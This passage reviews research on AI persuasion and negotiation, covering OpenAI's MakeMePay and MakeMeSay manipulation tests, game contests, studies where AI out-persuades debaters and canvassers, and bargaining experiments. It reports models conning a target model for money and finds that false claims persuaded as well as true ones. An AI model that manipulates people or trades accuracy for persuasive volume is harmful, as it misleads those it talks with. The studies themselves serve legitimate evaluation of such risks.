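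OpenAI has tested models' ability to manipulate in two simulated games with GPT-4o as the target. In MakeMePay, GPT-4o has $100 and instructions to use it rationally, and the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get some of it. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate". It wins only if GPT-4o can't guess the codeword afterwards.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason before it answers, had the best result in both games. It obtained a payment in 57 per cent of 1,000 conversations and won 72 per cent of its MakeMeSay games. Deep research, a reasoning system that OpenAI ran without its usual web access, won 24 per cent of its MakeMeSay games, a smaller share than GPT-4o won in the same role.

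Deep research conned its targets out of the most money in MakeMePay, 21 per cent of the total available, but GPT-4.5 got paid more often. GPT-4.5 often asked for just $2 or $3, which made success more likely but brought in less.

These results show that a model can be good at such games without reasoning first, but not that reasoning makes a model worse at them. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and OpenAI had trained it to converse naturally and understand what people want. A fair test would run the same model at several thinking budgets.

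Using GPT-4o as the target is also a problem, because it had no real money to lose and a longer or more insistent message may sway it where it wouldn't sway a person. OpenAI was already reconsidering these tests because the influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated contact or emotional dependence, which a single simulated conversation leaves out.

### Contests at poker and Werewolf

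In games, the rules decide who wins, so researchers don't need anyone to rate the messages. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models from early 2026 play chess, two-player poker and Werewolf. Every model used its developer's default settings, so the amount of thinking varied between models. The table gives chess ratings on the project's own scale, where the weakest model is at 0, and poker winnings in big blinds per 100 hands.

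| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess but lost money at poker, where Claude Opus 4.5 made a profit despite being poor at chess. Luck can't explain much of this, because each model played about 180,000 hands. Time pressure can't explain it either, because the models had up to an hour for each poker decision. A general ability to think further ahead would have put the same models on top in both games.

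Werewolf, like Diplomacy, mixes planning with talk. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who remove a player each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes someone out. The two Gemini models did best over about 31,000 games, and Gemini 3 Flash came fairly close to the top result for little more than the cost of a much weaker model. This compares different models and prices, not different amounts of thinking, so it doesn't establish that more thinking brings diminishing returns. The voters were also models, so talkative players may have had an advantage that they wouldn't have among people.

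Other poker contests have compared different models rather than different thinking budgets. In *Poker Arena* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 won 14 of 50 seven-player tournaments and finished well ahead of the runner-up, Grok 4. But the contest lasted only 1,000 hands, so the order of the weaker players could easily be luck.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models against GTO Wizard, a poker program that calculates a nearly unbeatable strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost to it by 20 big blinds per 100 hands, more than the professionals lost to Libratus in 2017. In one hand Claude held three fours but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen, and thinking for longer is little use after misreading the cards like that.

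Li and colleagues then gave the models advice from poker experts for each situation, such as which hands to bet and how to respond to a large raise. Opus 4.6's losses fell to 8 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13 to 6, so the advice helped it considerably even though it was already thinking at an extra-high effort level.

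## Persuasion experiments with human audiences

Until 2025, experiments with people suggested that AI was about as persuasive as a human writer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to distinguish from zero. But results varied widely between studies, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In four of the studies, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation. People writing a message in advance can usually take as long as they need, so AI had little chance to benefit from its speed in those studies.

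In a live conversation, a human persuader has to read, think and type while the other person waits. Newer AI systems are clearly more persuasive than humans in this setting, and one research team slowed the AI down to find out why.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and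 six turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and one reply.

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included random online workers and people who should have been hard to beat. The "selected laypeople" had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

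| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. The last row uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment, where AI did slightly better than its overall average. By that measure, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points before coaching.

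The debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

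No individual did as well as the AI average. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's. Adjusting for luck pulled extreme estimates towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as good as AI.

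Persuasive skill seems to vary much less between people than chess skill does. Untrained online workers moved people by about 5 points and coached debating champions by about 10, and the differences within each group were smaller than the gap between them. Style also made little difference. In 71 per cent of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

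AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and much larger among those who initially opposed the proposal. Of these, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person, depending on the group.

### Holding the AI to a human pace

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that AI led because of its throughput. In the first experiment, human debaters took about 95 seconds to send a 54-word reply. At the average typing speed of 52 words per minute, typing alone would take about 62 seconds, leaving about half a minute to read the other person's message and think. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came in less than a second.

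In the second experiment, some participants therefore talked with an AI that had to keep to the debaters' pace. The researchers delayed each of its replies by a random time averaging 92 seconds and told the models to write about 51 words. Models don't follow word limits exactly, so the researchers changed the requested length every day. If *E* is the average they wanted, *M* a model's average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already complete, the new target was

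(*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*).

A model that had averaged 61 words over the first half of its conversations would get a target of 41 for the second half, to bring its overall average to 51. The replies ended up averaging 55 words.

At that pace, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The slower AI did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted one. Participants talked with it for about as many turns (6.4 compared with 6.5), so the wait evidently didn't make them give up.

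Throughput may not explain all of AI's lead, though. The slowed AI copied the pace of debaters who had not yet been coached. Those debaters had trailed the unrestricted AI by 6.0 points, which leaves the slowed AI about 1.8 points ahead of them. This estimate combines results from two experiments and has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be chance.

### Counting claims

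The researchers had an automated system extract every fact-checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and check it by searching the web. Claim density, the number of such claims in a conversation whether accurate or not, averaged about 37 for the unrestricted AI and about 12 for the slowed one. The slowed AI made about a third as many claims in less than a fifth as many words, so it made more claims per word.

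Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The figure is so high partly because averaging cancels out most differences between individual conversations. It therefore doesn't measure how well claim density explains why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

Participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered. When the AI had to keep to a human pace, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, and people found the slower AI more human-like. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so people don't seem to respond to sheer length as some model audiences do.

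We can use the two AI conditions to estimate what doubling the number of claims is worth:

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points.

This calculation assumes that the claims, and not the delay, caused the whole difference, and that every doubling between 12 and 37 claims had the same effect. It fits the coaching result fairly well. Making 54 per cent more claims is about 0.6 of a doubling, which predicts a gain of 1.6 points. The measured gain was 1.0 points, with a margin of error of 1.5.

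The comparison between people and AI fits less well. The debaters' claim counts in the table are calculated from the reported increase of about 1.6 claims after coaching.

| Persuader | Words per message | Claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| AI at a human pace | 55 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | 37 | 0 |

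The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so at 2.6 points per doubling it should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, but they tied. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or persuaded people in ways other than making more claims. Comparing the coached debaters with the unrestricted AI gives only about 1.4 points per doubling. The gain per doubling is therefore quite uncertain, even though claim density fits the overall pattern well.

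Whichever figure is right, each added claim adds less persuasion than the one before. At 2.6 points per doubling, going from 12 to 13 claims adds 0.3 points, and going from 37 to 38 adds 0.1. The gain per doubling might hold steady for a while beyond 37 claims, but people would have to read all the extra claims. The unrestricted AI already wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, and doubling the claims at the same density would take about 3,800.

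Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. This last possibility is the most promising for a fast-thinking persuader, because it could work out beforehand which argument would convince the person and leave out the rest. If people are instead impressed by quantity, choosing arguments carefully wouldn't help.

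A persuader also gains little by taking time to check its facts. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

### What the slower AI can't tell us

The slowed AI wrote shorter messages and sent them later, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and delay. To do that, the researchers would have needed two more versions, one sending 55 words immediately and another sending 294 words after a minute and a half. The claim counts and ratings suggest that length mattered more. But over 6.4 turns, participants spent about ten minutes waiting for replies, which gave them time to get bored or think of objections.

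Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that long, rapid messages give people less chance to argue back in their heads. Attitudes that people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner, so if that were happening, AI's effect should have faded faster than human persuaders' did. It didn't, although the follow-up estimates are rough.

The experiment also doesn't measure the value of thinking time. The researchers imposed the delay and drew its length at random, and they didn't compare models that used the wait for reasoning with models that didn't. The paper's main text doesn't give the models' reasoning settings, but the sub-second replies suggest little reasoning. At 100 tokens per second, a model that starts its reply within a second has time for fewer than 100 tokens of reasoning. If the reported delay is the whole wait before a reply, the unrestricted AI beat world-class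 debaters while doing almost no thinking before each message.

Speed still helped the AI in another way, since no person can compose 294 words of relevant facts in a few seconds. But people might get some of the same benefit from preparation, because a campaigner with a file of prepared paragraphs could send long, factual messages almost immediately. The experiment's software didn't let anyone copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down. It is unknown whether debaters with such a file would have caught up with the AI.

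A small change to the design would isolate the effect of thinking time by holding message length and delay constant. Every AI persuader would send messages of about 55 words after 92 seconds, but only some would reason during the wait. At 75 tokens per second, those persuaders could generate nearly 7,000 tokens of reasoning per message.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

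People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group, and people who had talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but the larger difference was in how much the donors gave.

We don't know whether throughput was responsible here too, because this experiment didn't include a slowed AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in earlier research, conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, and the difference was largest for getting people to plan how they would give. They may have given these ratings simply because Claude had convinced them.

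The canvassers' usual advantages may not have helped them in a text chat with a stranger. The stakes were also tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to earlier tests applies here too, because giving away a £1 bonus barely goes against a person's interests.

### How much remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants about the same issues again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who responded, most of the effect had disappeared five to ten months after their conversations.

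| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The human persuaders' remaining effect could easily have been zero. The AI's effect was still detectable, but its lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

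These results complicate the argument that small advantages add up. If most of an effect disappears within months, a persuader has to keep coming back to maintain it. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, but they might also annoy people, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. The number of people a persuader can reach may matter more than whether the effect lasts or grows.

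### Bigger models, better training and a choice of drafts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, compared many ways of making AI more persuasive. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The table shows how much different changes added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Points gained |
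|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to give information, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 drafts, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 drafts, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
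| Tailoring messages to the person | 0.4 |

Model size had a modest effect. Ten times as much computation is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added about half a point. A larger model does more computation for each token, which is different from reasoning for longer. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed mainly in the later training that shapes how a model responds. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

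Choosing among drafts is a form of parallel thinking, so it is the closest these experiments came to testing extra thought on human audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a judge model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's attitude. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. The judge gave the persuader an imperfect way to test its drafts, which persuaders normally can't do at all.

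Going from one draft to twelve is about 3.6 doublings, so if every doubling helped equally, the gain was about 0.6 points per doubling for the open models and less than 0.2 for the commercial ones. Both figures may overstate the value of the extra drafting, because the gains also reflect what the judge learned from thousands of earlier conversations. The commercial models' gain was also uncertain, since they gained nothing in one experiment and 0.8 points in the next.

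Hackenburg and colleagues think the commercial models may have gained less because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. If so, writing more drafts would hardly help. A persuader that reasoned step by step might come up with an approach found in none of a dozen quick drafts, but the experiment didn't test that.

The small gain from tailoring also suggests that a persuader would gain little from using spare time to study its audience. In the simplest version, the model was given how strongly the person agreed at the start and why. Other versions used models trained on conversations along with each participant's age, gender, politics and similar details. No version added more than one point. Someone's private messages or years of posts might reveal much more, but the models in this study didn't have access to them.

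Giving information worked better than seven other approaches, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the approaches, each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. This matches the calculated gain from going from 12 to 13 claims in the 2026 experiments, and most of the 2025 conversations had roughly that many claims or fewer. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

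One month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift. In the 2026 experiments, about 14 per cent of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest that the effect fades fastest in the first few weeks.

### Models that reason, in front of human judges

None of these experiments ran the same model at several thinking budgets and measured the effect on people. The nearest substitute is to compare models that reason before answering with models that don't.

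OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) compares how persuasively people and models reply to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human judges read a post and a reply, then rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

A model's percentile is the chance that the judges rate a random reply from the model above a random reply from a human. GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first, scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, as did o1 and two related reasoning models. OpenAI (2025) reported the same range for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

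The scores suggest that reasoning didn't make a large difference, but the range is wide enough to hide a moderate one. A model at the 80th percentile wins four comparisons with human writers for each one it loses, and a model at the 90th wins nine. By the Elo formula, these are leads of about 240 and 380 points. The better model could therefore be 140 points stronger and beat the other in about 69 per cent of direct comparisons, although both would be described by the same range.

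OpenAI also had people compare short political messages from two models that argued for the same side, and pick the one they would find more persuasive on social media. In December 2024, a version of o1 without safety training won 47.1 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that o1 won 53.3 per cent, while o3-mini lost to GPT-4o. The two reports may have used different versions of GPT-4o, so the change doesn't show that o1 improved. Both o1 results are close to even, as we would expect if reasoning adds little to a short message.

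These comparisons have serious weaknesses. The models differed in training as well as in how much they reasoned, so differences in training could have offset a benefit from reasoning. The judges rated how persuasive a message seemed and didn't report whether it had changed their own minds. Both tests used single messages, so the models couldn't plan for a reply, and the reasoning models were early ones, now far behind the best.

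### Persuading people without asking what they think

Longer thinking should help most when a persuader has to find out what someone believes and plan around it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that requires this, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human players faced the same opponents.

The persuader wants the other player, the target, to choose proposal A out of three. Each proposal affects three things, which in one scenario about AI policy are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five and at first prefers another proposal, say C. If the target learned everything, it would choose B. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn certain others.

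A persuader that simply talks a lot will therefore usually fail. Two of the nine facts help, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. If the persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself, the chance of success is

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent with six facts and falls to about 3.4 per cent with twelve.

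In half of the setups, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the rest it had to ask. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and always chose the best proposal given what it had learned. In the second, people played the target with preferences the researchers assigned. In the third, people followed their own preferences. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

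| Target | Target's beliefs | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned preferences | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | Visible | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it could see the target's beliefs, but no better than chance when it had to find out what they were. Compared with people, it asked fewer questions (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. Its ability to reason before each message was evidently not enough to make it ask for the information it needed.

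o3 asked even fewer questions against people. With hidden beliefs and assigned preferences, it asked only 0.4 per game and still succeeded about half the time. However, its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the target's beliefs were visible. The samples were also small. The 94 per cent figure, for example, comes from 18 games.

To find out why people were easier to persuade than the program, Moore and colleagues worked out what it would have done after the same conversations. In the games with hidden beliefs and assigned preferences, the program would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2 per cent of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. People's choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, so they hadn't simply made mistakes. Sometimes two proposals looked equally good to the target, and the program kept its first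 choice while people could go along with the persuader. People also volunteered what they wanted to know, so a persuader could learn about them without asking.

When people used their own preferences, they could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 argued that strict safety controls often hide problems. That argument would not have affected the program, because its preferences were fixed.

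o3 ran at its default setting throughout, so we don't know whether a larger thinking budget would have made it ask better questions. Its failure against the program may also have had other causes. The program gave stock answers, and GPT-4o decided which of o3's messages counted as questions, so some of o3's attempts to learn about the target may have failed for technical reasons.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that planning matters less when the listener is cooperative. Most participants in persuasion experiments are, since they have agreed to talk and have little reason to hide their views. A buyer who won't reveal the highest price they would pay is more like the program, and a persuader who can't work out which questions to ask may do much worse with that buyer.

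## Negotiation experiments

Negotiators usually have good reason to hide what they want, because a seller who learns a buyer's highest price can ask for that price. Either side can also walk away, which limits how much the other can gain, no matter how long it thinks.

### Finding value and dividing it

A negotiator can gain by making the deal worth more in total or by getting a larger share of it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the first creating value and the second claiming value.

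Suppose someone is selling a used piano. The seller would accept as little as $800 if the buyer collects it, and the buyer would pay up to $1,000. These are their reservation prices, at which each would be just as happy with no deal. The seller owns a van and could deliver the piano for $40, while the buyer would have to pay movers $140. With delivery, the seller needs at least $840, and the buyer would pay up to $1,140.

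| Deal | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer collects, $900 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Buyer collects, $950 | $150 | $50 | $200 |
| Seller delivers, $990 | $150 | $150 | $300 |
| Seller delivers, $1,100 | $260 | $40 | $300 |

Thinking of the van adds $100 to the total, so both sides can end up better off. There are no other gains to find in this example, so arguing about the price only moves money from one side to the other.

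Most real deals involve more issues, but they don't necessarily need much more calculation. A job offer with seven issues and five options for each allows 5⁷, or 78,125, different packages. If each side's values for the issues add up, as they do in PieArena, the negotiators don't have to search through the packages. They can pick the option with the highest combined value for each issue, which takes 35 additions. Finding out the other side's values is harder than doing this arithmetic.

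### Time pressure and deadlines

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined earlier experiments that had created time pressure in different ways. Under high time pressure, negotiators conceded more, cooperated more and were more likely to reach a deal. The effect on their strategy was stronger close to the deadline and in simple negotiations, and weaker against an inflexible opponent. Cooperation rose less when people had an incentive to do well, so the effect may be smaller when a lot of money is at stake.

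Rushed negotiators can easily make poor deals. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two studies in which people under time pressure thought less systematically, relied more on rules of thumb and missed more chances for mutual gain. In the piano sale, a rushed buyer and seller might haggle over the price and never mention the van.

A fast machine could win a larger share by rushing a person, but it might shrink the total gain to be shared. For example, if the machine has no information about the buyer's $140 bill for movers, it depends on the buyer to mention it, and a rushed buyer may not think to do so.

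Deadlines also matter because waiting costs money, even if everyone thinks perfectly. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two bargainers take turns making offers, and whatever they can gain shrinks with every round. Suppose the seller keeps a fraction *s* of the value after a round of delay and the buyer keeps a fraction *b*. A seller who makes an offer must leave the buyer as much as the buyer could get by refusing and making the next one. If *x* is the seller's share when the seller proposes, and *y* the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, then

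*x* = 1 − *by* and *y* = 1 − *sx*,

which gives

*x* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *sb*).

If the surplus keeps 90 per cent of its value to both buyer and seller after each round, the seller gets 53 per cent of it. If the buyer's figure is only 40 per cent, the seller gets 94 per cent.

The model allows an endless chain of offers and counter-offers, but two lines of algebra give the outcome, so a player gains nothing by following the chain further. Faster replies don't help either. If each round reduces the deal's value by 1 per cent for the seller and 2 per cent for the buyer, the seller gets 67 per cent. If the rounds take half as long and these losses halve, the seller still gets 67 per cent.

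*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested language models in a more complicated version of this game, with 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts. The announced costs of delay accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in who got how much. The models' strength, the type of buyer and who went first accounted for the rest. When Liang and Xu removed all mention of delay costs, the models took 4.0 rounds to agree instead of 3.4, but the total value of their deals hardly changed, so the models, unlike people, seem to overlook little when they hurry.

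### Three seconds of silence

Brief pauses can help negotiators find value. In *Silence is golden*, Curhan, Overbeck and colleagues (2022) first recorded pairs of people playing a job candidate and a recruiter as they negotiated a pay package with several issues. A computer program picked out every silence of at least three seconds. Walsh reports in *In negotiation, use silence to improve outcomes for all* that breakthroughs were more likely after these silences than at any other point.

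That could mean that people pause when they are close to a solution. In three further studies, the researchers therefore told at least one negotiator in some pairs to use silence. This instruction increased value creation and worked better than telling people to solve problems together. Those who paused also showed signs of more deliberate thinking and were less likely to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

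Curhan and colleagues also considered whether silence might intimidate the other side into giving way, but they found no link between silence and either the share a negotiator won or how the other person felt about the negotiation. The one exception to the benefits of silence came when the researchers emphasised the difference in status between candidates and recruiters. Silence then didn't help candidates create value, and it made them feel worse about the process.

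A silence gives both people time to think, so we can't infer from its effect how much one side would gain if only that side had extra time. It may also help mainly by interrupting a bad habit, in which case each second after the third would add much less. A language model can think while the other person types, so it doesn't need the silence.

Some preparation takes very little time, such as deciding to hold out for $1,100 instead of $950. Hossiep et al. (2020) combined studies of negotiators' goals and found that harder goals led to better individual results in every kind of negotiation, while more specific goals made no difference.

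### Language models with more time to think

Liang and Xu also ran one of the few bargaining experiments that varied only how much a model thinks. GPT-5.2 played both sides in 240 negotiations at each of three effort levels. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, and the two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The table shows total value as a percentage of the most the two sides could have gained together.

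| Reasoning effort | Rounds | Total value | Total value after the cost of delay | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

Models that thought more reached agreement sooner and lost less to delay. Most of this gain came between low and medium effort, and the difference between medium and high effort could be due to chance. The deals were no better, but they had little room to improve because they were at 97 per cent of the maximum. The buyer's share fell by about five points, which could also be due to chance.

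Both sides always had the same effort level, so we don't know whether a negotiator that thinks longer than its opponent gets a larger share. That question is more relevant to a fast machine facing a slow person.

In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains from switching reasoning on. In Deal or No Deal, one of their three games, two players divide a set of items that they value differently, then submit their claims in secret. If the claims conflict, neither player gets points. Scores run from 0 to 100. The same model played both sides, except that some pairs used separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions.

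| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 87.9 |
| Claude 4 | 90.1 | 94.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 22.5 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and a version retrained to reason | 43.5 | 24.3 |

With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 56 points and Claude 4 only 4, since Claude already did well without it. Some of GPT-5's improvement may come from following instructions better, because the game ends as soon as a player breaks the format rules, and unfinished games lower the score. Across all three games in English, GPT-5's average rose from 62.5 to 95.2, but Hakimov and colleagues report that reasoning raised costs by nearly 400 per cent. Their scores measure how well the two players did together, so they don't show whether reasoning helps one player at the other's expense.

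Talking openly can replace a lot of reasoning in such a game. In one example, the items were a book, two hats and two balls. The first player valued each ball at 4 points, each hat at 1 and the book at 0, while the second valued the book at 6 and each hat and ball at 1. The players told each other roughly what they liked best, and the second player's first suggestion reached the highest possible combined total of 16 points.

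Zhu and colleagues added thinking in a more structured way, by making the model work out what both sides seemed to want and then write a plan before each message. They tested this on a job negotiation in which 23 pairs of business students had averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale of total value. As in chess, extra thinking helped the weaker players most. When GPT-5 negotiated with itself, the extra steps raised its average only from 0.960 to 0.970, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0.800 to 0.903 and Grok 3 from 0.854 to 0.962.

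### Thinking about a particular opponent

Extra computation may be more useful when it goes into predicting one particular opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that negotiate with the same opponent many times. In their system, a second model imitates the opponent, based on the earlier negotiations. The system then drafts several strategies, plays each one out against the imitation and uses the one that does best.

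This improved results significantly over repeated negotiations. Without it, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to improve over 20 negotiations in a row, even though they could look back at the earlier ones. The paper also proves that no single strategy in its games is the best reply to every opponent, so a negotiator can't find one best approach and reuse it on everybody.

However, the opponents were other models, which may be easier for a language model to imitate than people are. The method also requires a history with the opponent, which someone selling a piano to a stranger doesn't have.

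Calculation alone can also win more than conversation does. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical programs in the same bargaining games. The programs gained the most by making aggressive proposals, even though the other players often rejected them. People and language models gained similar amounts in total, and both evidently missed gains that were available, at least in games with fixed rules.

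### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with MBA students at the end of a negotiation course. In the first exercise, students tried to sell it a property and negotiated only the price. In 68 completed deals, GPT-5 got 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average. It beat the students with or without the extra planning steps, and the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

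In the second exercise, a job offer negotiation with seven issues, GPT-5 always used the planning steps. The students got 53.8 per cent in 40 completed deals, which is not significantly more than half.

The students did the first exercise in class and the second in their own time, just after being taught how to handle several issues at once. They may have done better because they had longer to think, but the teaching or the type of negotiation could also explain it. Both results leave out the roughly 8 per cent of negotiations that ended without a deal.

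### Warmth and preparation in a competition

A negotiator gains nothing by demanding a large share if the other side walks away. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. In the final round, the AI negotiators bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance, meaning how firmly the instructions told the negotiator to push for its own interests.

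Warm negotiators won more overall because they reached more deals. In negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold ones, while dominant negotiators claimed more. In the piano sale, a seller who gets $200 of the $300 surplus but closes 70 per cent of deals averages $140, while one who settles for $150 and closes 95 per cent averages $142.50.

Negotiators kept walking away from an AI negotiator instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). But Jared Curhan, who worked on both the competition and the silence studies, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to put up with rudeness.

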